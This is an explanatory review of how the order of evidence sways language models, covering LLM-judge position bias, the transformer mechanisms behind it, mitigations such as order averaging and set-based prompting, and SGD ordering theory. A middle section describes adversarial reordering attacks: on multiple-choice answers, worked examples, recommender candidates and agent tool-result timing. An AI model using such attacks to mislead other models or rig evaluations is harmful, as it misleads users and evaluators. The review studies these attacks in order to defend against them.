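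A test of evidence order also has to keep the instructions in the same place. *Same evidence, different judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier design in which a model saw a picture and a false description of it. The task instructions and a warning moved along with the description, and putting the picture last lowered the share of answers that followed the picture by 28.6 percentage points. With the instructions and warning fixed at the start, the same change raised that share by 9.5 points.

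### Moving evidence within a prompt

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tested how the position of a single item affects models' judgments. The models read ten summaries of biological experiments, one that strongly supported a hypothesis and nine that were neutral, and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The supporting summary appeared in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the others stayed in the same order. The paper reports how much the models' belief differed between the first position and the average of the three later ones, measured in decibans (ten decibans multiply the odds by ten). The last column converts each difference into its effect on a belief of 50 percent.

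| Model | Extra influence of first place (decibans) | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 56% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 54% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 51% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 48% |

Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities. Its classifier version outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts of any model they tested, but position also affected it most, so an accurate model can still be sensitive to order. Whether a test detects an effect also depends on which positions it compares. For Ibis0 without reasoning, putting a piece of evidence last raised the stated belief as much as putting it first, so comparing only those two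 positions would have shown no effect.

These effects are small, perhaps because the other nine summaries were neutral, so none contradicted the supporting one. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested conflicting evidence. Four models answered controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, after reading equal amounts of text for and against. All four were more likely to keep their original answer when the text supporting it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of keeping it was 3.5 percent higher than with the opposite order.

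Naphade's results suggest that repetition sways models more than order does, though someone who controls only the order of the evidence can't use repetition. When all the added documents opposed a model's original answer, several paraphrases of one document reversed the answer in 70 to 77 percent of cases, compared with 63 to 68 percent for distinct documents.

The recency effect was much stronger in Li and colleagues' main experiments, where a picture or sound recording contradicted a written description. They tested three vision models and three speech models on two datasets each. In all twelve combinations, the models followed the picture or recording more often when it came last, with increases of 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. One vision model, Idefics3, gave the answer that matched the picture 67 percent of the time when the false description came last and 95 percent when the picture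 did. Order made little difference when unrelated text replaced the false description, so it seems to matter mainly when sources conflict.

When Li and colleagues replaced the pictures with a true and a false description, the results ranged from an 11-point advantage for putting the true one first to a 56-point advantage for putting it last. So the recency effect is consistent for pictures but not for text. A manipulator who knows only that a prompt contains conflicting documents can't be confident which position is better, and would benefit from testing the model first.

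In *Elicitation Matters*, language models received points on an unknown curve one at a time and predicted the rest of it. The same points arrived with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions don't depend on the order of the data, received the same sequences and became steadily more certain. The language models' confidence, measured by the probability they assigned to the digits they wrote, fell at first and later recovered. It stopped falling sooner when the most informative points came first. Even after receiving all the points, the language models could give different results for different orders.

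The researchers also inserted one misleading point, either midway through the sequence or late in it. Accuracy dropped abruptly in both cases, but recovered less when the point came late. A manipulator may therefore benefit from delaying a misleading point until just before the decision. The models had to answer immediately, though, so the experiment doesn't show how they behave when they can reason first.

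### When order changes the evidence itself

Some order experiments with several interacting models do not isolate the effect of order. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the case of a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Language models played the parent, a pediatrician and specialists in neurology, psychiatry and rheumatology, who disagreed about whether an infection could cause such symptoms. The researchers ran each of six consultation orders three times and scored the pediatrician's belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10.

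The pediatrician's belief depended significantly on the order of consultations. Rheumatologists, who were the most open to an infectious cause, had the most influence when the child saw them early. But each specialist could order laboratory tests and write notes in a shared medical record that later specialists read, so a different order produced different tests and notes. Hiding the early notes reduced their influence on later judgments, which supports the idea that the record's content partly caused the order effect.

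This is still a realistic way to manipulate learners. Someone who schedules the consultations can influence which evidence the others create without writing any of it. That person has more power than a manipulator who can only reorder existing evidence.

### Models as judges of two answers

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. They use these verdicts to compare other models, so a judge that favors answers in one position can distort the comparison. The standard test swaps the order of the two answers and counts how often the judge picks a different answer.

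*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports flip rates for 17 judges on two collections of questions, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. In MT-Bench, the reference verdicts are expert preferences between two replies. JudgeBench has harder questions on which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows nine of the judges and the average for all 17.

| Judge | Verdicts that flip, MT-Bench | Verdicts that flip, JudgeBench |
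|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Some flips happen by chance, because a judge can change its verdict even when it receives the same prompt twice. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, but about one verdict in a hundred could still change by chance, so perhaps half of their few flips are noise. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge when prompts were repeated, yet it also had the highest flip rate. Repeating the same prompt would make Qwen 3 8B look very reliable, because a judge that always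 favors the same position gives the same verdict every time.

Flips become much more common when the two candidates are nearly equal. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) asked four judges to compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The summaries were similar in length because judges otherwise tended to choose the longer one. When the judges had to name a winner, their verdicts flipped on 24 to 53 percent of pairs. GPT-OSS-120b flipped on about a quarter of these pairs, compared with 5 percent in MT-Bench and 12 percent in JudgeBench.

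The layout of the prompt largely determined which position the judges favored. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first on 52 percent of pairs and whichever came second on only 1 percent. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first on 7 percent and the second on 26 percent. The same model can therefore show a primacy effect in one prompt and a recency effect in another. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favored the summary next to the article.

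GPT-4o-mini favored different positions in two studies, so it is misleading to call a model "primacy-biased" without describing the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, found that it chose whichever candidate came second both times on 273 pairs, and whichever came first both times on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position even more strongly, by 794 pairs to 1, while the split for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 68 to 38.

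A verdict that flips when the two answers are swapped doesn't show which answer is better. If one of the answers is right, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. A verdict that stays the same can also be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges agreed with the reference answers in JudgeBench on only 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't change their verdicts.

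Whoever controls the order in which a judge sees two models' answers can gain most when the answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge always picks the second answer on 20 percent of pairs and splits the rest evenly between the two models. A developer would win 60 percent of the comparisons if its answers always came second, but 40 percent if they always came first.

### Newer models and reasoning

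The strongest recent models seem to be much less sensitive to order, but smaller models released at about the same time can still be quite sensitive. In Norman and colleagues' results, the rate of flips on JudgeBench fell from 18.1 percent for GPT-4.1 to 10.5 percent for GPT-5.4, and from 14.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 8.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On MT-Bench, the rate also fell for the Claude models, from 7.4 to 4.1 percent, but rose for the GPT models, from 7.8 to 11.4 percent. A newer model may find the correct answer more often, and so rely less on position, without being any better at choosing between two equally good replies.

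Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning in the models that offered it, so their results don't show what reasoning contributes. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models when correct evidence came before or after conflicting evidence. The order generally affected reasoning models less, and it affected o3-mini least. But reasoning models differ from other models in many other ways, so reasoning itself may not explain the result.

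The two matched pairs in the table of scientific evidence give a cleaner comparison because each pair is the same model with and without written reasoning. Reasoning reduced the extra influence of first place by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0. This removed most of Qwen3's primacy effect, but it turned Ibis0's small primacy effect into a slightly larger recency effect. So reasoning may shift influence from early to later evidence without making a model order-invariant.

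Naphade found that asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the models' average probabilities by less than half a percentage point. However, the models produced this reasoning only after answering, so it may simply have justified the answers they had already given. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

### Do models update like Bayesians?

Language models can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Some researchers have suggested that it works like Bayesian updating. If so, shuffling the examples should not change the model's predictions when their order carries no information.

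*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests this idea through the martingale property, which means that a learner can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. Suppose a Bayesian who initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely sees seven heads in ten tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 8/12, or 66.7 percent. Another head would raise it to 69.2 percent, and a tail would lower it to 61.5 percent. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives

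0.667 × 69.2% + 0.333 × 61.5% = 66.7%

A learner's expected future belief is the same as its current belief. If it were higher, the learner would already have a reason to raise its current belief.

To apply the test, the researchers give a language model a series of observations, let it generate the rest, and check whether its later predictions drift from its earlier ones by more than a Bayesian model's would. In one experiment, they gave the model 100 observations about an imaginary disease and had it generate 50 more. They repeated this 80 times, shuffling the original observations each time. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that language models can violate the martingale property.

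Failing the martingale test shows that a model is sensitive to order somewhere, because any learner that gives a series the same probability in every order has the martingale property. But a model can pass and still be very sensitive to order. For example, suppose the fixed-fraction learner described earlier expects heads with probability 0.7 and moves a fifth of the way toward each result. Its belief becomes 0.76 after a head and 0.56 after a tail. The average, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, is 0.7, so the learner passes, yet someone who chooses the order of a long series of tosses can move its belief to almost any value. Reordering the evidence and comparing the answers is therefore a more useful way to assess the risk of manipulation.

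*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same property to measure entrenchment, by testing whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change after reasoning or new evidence. If models tend to move further toward claims they already lean toward, they resemble Rabin and Schrag's agent, who misreads contrary signals as support.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that sensitivity to order doesn't refute the Bayesian account outright, and propose measuring how much it reduces predictive accuracy. They found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to a "plug-in" estimate, which uses the observed frequency as the probability. After three heads in three tosses, for example, the plug-in estimate for another head is 100 percent, while the Bayesian above would say 80 percent.

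Both sides of this debate can be right, since a model can be close to Bayesian on average and still give different answers when the evidence is reordered. But being accurate on average does little to protect a model from someone who chooses the order, because that person can choose one of the orders that lead to the worst answers.

A model can combine evidence badly even if nobody can manipulate it by reordering the evidence. In another test of Bayesian behavior, the October 2026 study of scientific evidence paired a supporting result with an equally strong opposing one and checked whether their joint effect matched the sum of their separate effects. It averaged over both orders to cancel any order effect. Qwen3 without reasoning was off by 7.54 decibans, a factor of nearly six in the odds, while GPT-5.6-sol was off by 0.26.

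### Orders chosen to mislead a model

The experiments so far used orders that researchers chose for comparison. An attacker can search for the most harmful order, which can do much more damage. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023), an attack of this kind on multiple-choice questions rearranged the answer options and reduced the accuracy of Llama2-7B, now an old model, from 52 to 16 percent. Even a simple preference for one position can cause a fall like this. A model that always chose the first of four options would score about 25 percent in an ordinary test, but zero if an attacker always put the correct answer somewhere else.

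Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, rearranged the worked examples that users put in a prompt to show a model how to do a task. They gave LLaMA-3-8B two to six examples and tried every order, up to 720. They scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. The worst order scored half the average or less in over 50 percent of test cases on one task and over 80 percent on another. Adding examples generally improved the average score but could lower the worst-case score. A small network trained to propose harmful orders lowered scores almost as much as trying every order.

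These figures are for an unusually well-informed attacker, since Chen and colleagues' attacker uses the reference answer to find the most harmful order. Making a model's answer worse is also easier than steering it toward a particular conclusion, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. But finding a harmful order can take little computing. *The Power of Order* (2026) presents an attack that rearranges a table without changing its meaning so that a model answers questions about it wrongly. The search takes about ten seconds per question on one high-end graphics processor.

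*Ranked by Position* (2026) tests an attack that comes closer to steering. The attacker tries to make a language model recommend particular products or films, and can change only the order in which the model reads the candidates. The target items were marked irrelevant to the user in the test data, and the model had ranked them outside its top five. In the most vulnerable setting, reordering moved 57 percent of them into the top five. The attack worked much better on Amazon products than on films.

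Across 24 pairings of a model with a product category or film data, the recommenders whose rankings changed more under ordinary reordering were also more vulnerable to the deliberate ordering attack. An operator can therefore estimate the risk by shuffling the candidates, without designing an attack.

Attackers have another way to control order when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out a task over several steps using tools such as search engines. *ChronosAttack* (2026) considers an attacker who controls when each tool finishes, and therefore which result the agent reads first. The agent may make a provisional choice before the other results arrive, then interpret them in light of that choice. If the agent acts before the last result arrives, the attacker has also withheld evidence.

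## Why do language models favor some positions, and what makes them less sensitive to order?

Much of the research on this question goes back to *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They put an answer in one of several documents in a prompt and varied that document's position. Models found the answer most reliably near the beginning or the end, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, report that the dip tends to be smaller in larger models. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the pattern also changes as a prompt approaches the maximum length a model can read.

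The 2023 experiment tested whether models find information, not how much weight they give it. A model can find two conflicting documents and still favor the first, so the causes of the U-shape may explain only part of the order effects described in the previous section.

### How a transformer registers order

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with more weight on those that match it well. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that a transformer with no other information about order treats all rearrangements of a text alike, including "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Designers add this information in two ways.

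One reason language models favor some positions is causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. If a prompt contains report A and then report B, the model's representation of B can draw on A, but not the reverse. Swapping the reports changes how the model represents both. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) demonstrates how strict this limit can be with a task that requires moving information from later positions to earlier ones, restoring a shuffled sequence to its original order. Accuracy was no better than guessing with causal attention and almost perfect without it.

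The other is position encoding, which adds information about each token's position. Some encodings lower the match between two tokens in proportion to their distance apart. Rotary encodings, which the Llama models use, rotate the numbers that represent each token by an angle proportional to its position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, a small model that reads images and text, on 75 multiple-choice questions with the four options in all 24 orders. It chose the same answer in every order on 49 percent of the questions. They then changed both mechanisms, setting the options' positions and the attention between them (which options could draw on which) by content instead of by place in the prompt. This raised the figure to 96 percent. Changing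 only the positions lowered it from 49 to 20 percent, and changing only the attention lowered it to 27 percent. The two mechanisms evidently work together, and changing only one can make the model more sensitive to order.

### Why the beginning and the end count most

Causal attention favors early tokens because their influence builds up from layer to layer. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the first token makes up all of its own representation, half of the middle token's, and a third of the last token's. In the second layer, the last token averages these three representations, so the first token's share of the last token's representation rises from a third to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61 percent.

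*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with attention alone, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as layers are added, whatever the text. Real models don't collapse this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to residual connections, which add each token's previous representation to the result of attention. The table continues the three-token example. Each cell gives the shares of the first, middle and last token in the last token's representation.

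| Layers | Attention only | Half attention, half previous representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With residual connections, the middle token has the smallest share of influence after two or three layers. In real models, the balance between attention and the previous representation varies from layer to layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated this balance for each layer and used it to predict each position's influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their predictions were about 85 percent closer to the measured influence than predictions that ignored residual connections or assumed an equal balance.

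Position encodings that favor nearby tokens also pull influence toward the end. For an encoding with a distance penalty of m per token, Wu and colleagues estimate that the most influential token lies about

t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back, where t is the number of layers after the first. With 24 such layers and m = 0.5, that is 37 tokens back, and with m = 1 it is 14. More layers shift influence toward the beginning, and a steeper penalty shifts it toward the end. The pull of nearby text may also be why most of the judges in the previous section favored the summary next to the article.

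### What the training data contribute

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to match an item with one of eight labeled items earlier in the sequence. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favored early positions more strongly. A U-shape appeared only when the match was always first or last in the training data, and only in networks with position encodings. Herasimchyk and colleagues seem to explain the U-shape without such data, but they estimated their layer balances from models already trained on ordinary text, so their results don't rule out that the text contributed.

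Salvatore and colleagues tested what models learn when a task requires them to remember different parts of a list. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, which makes every position equally important. The other was to repeat only the last few nouns (one to seven).

The models that learned to repeat whole lists did so almost perfectly, but they strongly tended to start with the first nouns. Those that learned to repeat the last few nouns showed a recency effect. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together and had to recall the whole list, they recalled nouns at the start and end better than those in the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

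The recency effect matches what the second task rewards. The primacy effect is more surprising, because the first task rewards all positions equally. To test whether primacy comes from reading in one direction, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on the whole-list task. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a summary forward, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets each token use information from the tokens before and after it, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start recalling from any of them. These results support the idea that one-directional reading causes primacy, although T5 also differs from the other models in other ways.

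Many transformers also have attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract much of the attention even when they carry little meaning. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers where the first token drew the most attention. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shaped recall curve disappeared and recall fell across the whole list. Models trained only to recall the last few nouns were hardly affected. So a developer who removes attention sinks to reduce primacy may also impair the model's recall of everything else.

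Attention isn't necessary for a U-shape. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, studied models that have no attention at all. Mamba keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each token:

new memory = A × old memory + B × new input

The fixed-fraction learner described earlier follows a rule of the same form, with A equal to 1 − k and B equal to k. In Mamba, A and B depend on the input and differ between the memory's many channels. Old inputs fade exponentially in channels where A is well below 1, which produces recency, but a channel can retain the first inputs for a long time if its A stays close to 1.

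The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter Mamba model lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end. Disabling the long-memory channels at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect. Inserting random words before the question reduced recall at all positions, especially the latest ones. The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb, so the disadvantage of a position also depends on how easily the model can confuse the statement there with the others.

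### Averaging over orders

A user can remove the effect of order without changing the model by running it on every possible order of the items and averaging the stated probabilities. The average is exactly the same whatever order the items arrived in, because the set of possible orders is the same. But n items have n! orders, so five items need 120 runs and ten need over three million.

The average over a random sample of orders is a good approximation of the average over all of them. Suppose a model's stated probability varies across the orders of ten items with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average over k random orders then typically differs from the full average by about 10/√k points, which is 5 points for four orders, 2 for 25 and 1 for 100. The number of runs needed depends on the accuracy required and hardly at all on the number of items. A manipulator who chooses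 the original order can't steer the remaining error unless they can predict which orders the software will draw.

Another shortcut is to rotate the list. Five items need five runs (ABCDE, BCDEA and so on), and each item occupies each position once. This cancels any preference for particular positions, but not effects that depend on which items come before others, because B still directly follows A in four of the five runs.

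Two items have only two possible orders, so running both averages over every order. Developers who use a model to judge two answers can therefore run it in both orders, accept the verdict if it stays the same, and record a tie if it changes. This doubles the number of judgments, but the result no longer depends on which answer was originally first, apart from any randomness in the judge. It also removes any advantage from always placing one developer's answers second, provided that each tie counts as half a win for both sides.

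Ties can be common, since judges in the previous section reversed up to 53 percent of their verdicts on similar summaries when the order was swapped. Discarding ties leaves only the easier comparisons, but averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders settles many of them. If a judge gives an answer a 90 percent chance of being better when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second, the average is 65 percent, so that answer wins. For five candidates, judging all ten pairs in both orders takes 20 runs, compared with 120 for every ordering of all five. However, the pairwise verdicts may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

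### Hiding the order from the model

A different approach changes how the model processes a prompt, so that the order of chosen passages cannot affect the answer. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, call their version set-based prompting. The user marks which passages are interchangeable, and the software makes two changes:

- It numbers the positions in every marked passage from the same starting point. If the question occupies positions 1 to 20, each passage starts at position 21.
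- It prevents tokens in one marked passage from drawing on tokens in another. Text after the passages can draw on all of them.

Each passage's representation then depends only on its own words and the text before all the passages, so it is the same wherever the passage stands. The text after the passages receives a weighted sum over them, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This holds in every layer, so the final answer doesn't depend on the order of the passages, though it still depends on the order of words within each one.

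Egressy and Stühmer (2025) show in *Set-LLM* why giving statements the same positions is not enough when every word can draw on every other. The model could not distinguish "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because the same words would occupy the same positions. Keeping the statements separate preserves the link between each city and its description.

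Set-based prompting needs one run and slightly less computation than usual, but it requires access to the model's internal code. It also gives the model prompts unlike those in its training data. In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' two tests with multiple-choice questions, accuracy mostly stayed within the range that ordinary reordering produces. On one of the tests, however, Llama 3's accuracy was as low as with the worst ordinary order. The guarantee also fails if the user numbers the options, because the numbers convey an order.

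Further training can recover lost accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) found that training on set-based prompts significantly improved accuracy. Egressy and Stühmer adapted five models in a similar way and report that the adapted models matched or outperformed the ordinary versions on randomly ordered options. Cheng and colleagues compared several remedies in three small models. Their tests changed the order of answer options, images or worked examples, or of an image and the question about it. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over eight sets of tests.

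| Model | Unmodified, average order | Unmodified, correct in every order | Majority vote over all orders | Shared positions, correct in every order | Shared positions and training, correct in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.1 | 44.3 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.4 | 56.6 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 69.2 |

Voting needed 2 to 24 runs per question and left each model about as accurate as it was with an average order. It protects against a badly chosen order but doesn't make the model better at the task. Shared positions with training did better than voting in two of the three models and needed only one run.

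Even when a model's design mathematically guarantees that order won't matter, rounding can make it matter. Computers round numbers, so adding the same terms in a different order can give a slightly different sum and change a close decision. When Cheng and colleagues used the low-precision arithmetic common in language models, LLaVA with shared positions still changed its answer on 7 percent of the 75 questions. Using higher precision or adding the terms in a fixed order made all the answers consistent.

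Isolating passages also hurts performance when they need to be read together. When Cheng and colleagues prevented an image and its question from drawing on each other, average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. Allowing both to draw on each other, still with shared positions, recovered 11 points. McIlroy-Young and colleagues hid an answer in one of ten documents and found that isolating a few groups of documents from one another seemed to work better than isolating all ten. Isolation might also make it harder for a model to detect that two newspapers printed the same agency report, because it can compare the two articles only in the text that follows them.

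### Training for consistency

Developers can instead train a model to give similar answers in different orders. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, included this in a method whose main purpose is to stop models from counting repeated reports as new evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B on artificial cases in which each report stated whether it contained a new measurement or repeated an earlier one. One part of the training penalized any difference between the model's log-odds when two new reports arrived in opposite orders. For small differences the penalty is

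½ × (log-odds after A, then B − log-odds after B, then A)²

The researchers tested what each part contributed by leaving some out. All three versions in the table learned the correct probabilities for some of the cases.

| Training penalizes | Average difference between orders (log-odds) | Drift after eight repeated reports (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to repeated or irrelevant reports | 0.118 | 0.098 |
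| That, and updates of the wrong size | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Both, and differences between orders | 0.036 | 0.096 |

Near a belief of 50 percent, these order differences amount to about 3, 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points. Most of the improvement came before the researchers added the order penalty, when they taught the model how much each new report should change its belief. A model that adds the right amount for each report, whatever came before it, should reach nearly the same belief in any order. The order penalty reduced the difference slightly further but made the model react more to repetition. These figures come from a single training run, so small differences between versions may not recur.

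Unlike set-based prompting, this training guarantees nothing about a new prompt, and a low average difference can hide a few very bad orders.

### When order should matter

A language model that was fully invariant to order would be useless, since it would ignore word order. The order of whole passages often carries meaning too. The program "set x to 2, then add 1 to x" does not work with its steps reversed. If undated messages disagree about whether a server is working, and the prompt presents them as an unordered set, the model cannot tell which came last.

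Adding dates to the messages solves this problem. In arguments, the user should similarly mark a claim and its reply as one passage, because a model that reads a reply that begins "this is wrong because" in isolation can't represent what "this" refers to. The user therefore has to decide which passages are interchangeable, and must allow for cases where the sender's choice of order conveys information.

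## Which guarantees hold against a badly chosen order?

Some learners give the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, so nobody can manipulate them through order alone. Full-batch gradient descent, for example, adds up the gradients of all the training examples before it changes the parameters, and apart from rounding, a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Another example is fitting a straight line by least squares. The best slope and intercept depend on only five totals: the number of points and the sums of x, y, x² and xy. A computer can add the points to these totals in any order and then solve for the line.

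People who train large models use neither method. No small set of totals determines the best parameters of a neural network. Full-batch descent is possible, but *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow* (Kim, Cha and Yun, 2025) points out that it takes a lot of computation when there are very many examples. In the earlier case with 50,000 training examples, SGD makes 500 corrections in the time full-batch descent needs for one. With full-batch descent, a language model that passes through its data only once would get a single correction. Trainers therefore use SGD, even though its result depends on order. Mathematicians have tried to work out how much harm a bad order can do.

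### How much a bad order slows training

The clearest theorems concern strongly convex problems, where the average error over all the examples forms a bowl that has a single lowest point and curves upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction. The condition number is the ratio of the greatest curvature of the error on any single example to that minimum. A low number means a round bowl, and a high number usually means a long, narrow one, where SGD takes many steps to reach the bottom.

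The table shows how quickly the excess error (the average error minus its lowest possible value) shrinks with n examples and K epochs. The rates leave out constants and logarithms, and apply when each correction uses one example.

| How the trainer orders the examples | Excess error | With n = 1,000 and K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible order | 1/K² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent random draws, repeats allowed | 1/(nK) | 10⁻⁵ |
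| Random reshuffling | 1/(nK²) | 10⁻⁷ |
| Gradient balancing (GraB) | 1/(n²K²) | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 1/K² guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses a new order for every epoch, provided the error on each example is convex and there are more epochs than the condition number. *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (Safran and Shamir, 2019) proved that the guarantee can't be improved much. It constructed simple problems in which a fixed order leaves an excess error of at least this size, whatever constant learning rate the trainer picks.

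On these problems, a manipulator who controls only the order can therefore delay training but not prevent it from succeeding. In the example, the worst order leaves 1,000 times as much error as reshuffling, which the trainer could make up for by training for about 3,200 epochs instead of 100. The trainer also has to lower the learning rate roughly in proportion to 1/(nK). If the rate stays the same regardless of the length of training, the error stops shrinking, as it did for the one-parameter network described earlier.

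A trainer can also draw one random order and reuse it in every epoch, which in general gives the same rate as reshuffling. But when the error on every example is exactly quadratic and there are many more examples (n) than epochs (K), reshuffling reduces the excess error to about 1/(nK³), while a single shuffle leaves it at 1/(nK²).

### Why the order changes the rate

At the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero, although each one may be large. If an epoch starts there, then after a few updates the parameters have moved by the learning rate times the running total of the gradients so far. The next gradient is computed at this new point instead of the minimum, so it is slightly wrong, and the error grows with the distance from the minimum. A good order limits this error by keeping the running total small.

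For example, suppose 500 examples pull a parameter up by one unit and 500 pull it down by one. If all the upward pulls come first, the running total reaches 500. In a random order, it is typically about 16 away from zero halfway through the epoch. If upward and downward pulls alternate, it never exceeds 1. As the number of examples n increases, the total grows in proportion to n when the upward pulls come first and to √n in a random order, but it doesn't grow when the pulls alternate.

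A rough calculation turns these totals into the rates in the table. Let S be the typical size of the running total and η the learning rate, and ignore the curvatures. The mistakes in one epoch push the parameters off target by about η² × n × S. The bowl pulls them back by about η × n × their distance from the lowest point. These balance at a distance of η × S. With η at about 1/(nK), and with excess error proportional to the square of the distance, this gives

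excess error ≈ (S / (nK))²

Setting S to n gives 1/K², setting it to √n gives 1/(nK²), and setting it to 1 gives 1/(n²K²). The full proofs follow a similar plan. They treat an epoch as one step of full-batch descent plus an accumulated error, then show that the error is small.

*GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) uses this idea to find orders that are better than random. During each epoch, the algorithm subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient and gives the result a plus or minus sign, chosen to keep the signed running total near zero. In the next epoch, the examples with a plus come first, in their old order, and those with a minus come last, in reverse order. After each plus example, the new running total is half the sum of the old and signed running totals at that example. If the signed total is small, each epoch cuts the running total roughly in half. *A Unified Analysis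 of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) describes how repeating this brings the running total down to the size of the signed total.

In practice the gradients change as the parameters move, and the average isn't known until the epoch ends. *Coordinating Distributed Example Orders for Provably Accelerated Training* (2023) explains that GraB therefore uses an out-of-date average. GraB also avoids storing a separate gradient for every example. Lu and colleagues report that it can outperform random reshuffling on image and language tasks, in both training and validation.

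Cha, Lee and Yun (2023) proved in *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* that no other way of choosing orders can improve on how GraB's worst-case rate depends on n and K. However, the constant in GraB's guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The guarantee is therefore better than the one for random reshuffling only when there are many more examples than parameters, and many neural networks have more parameters than examples.

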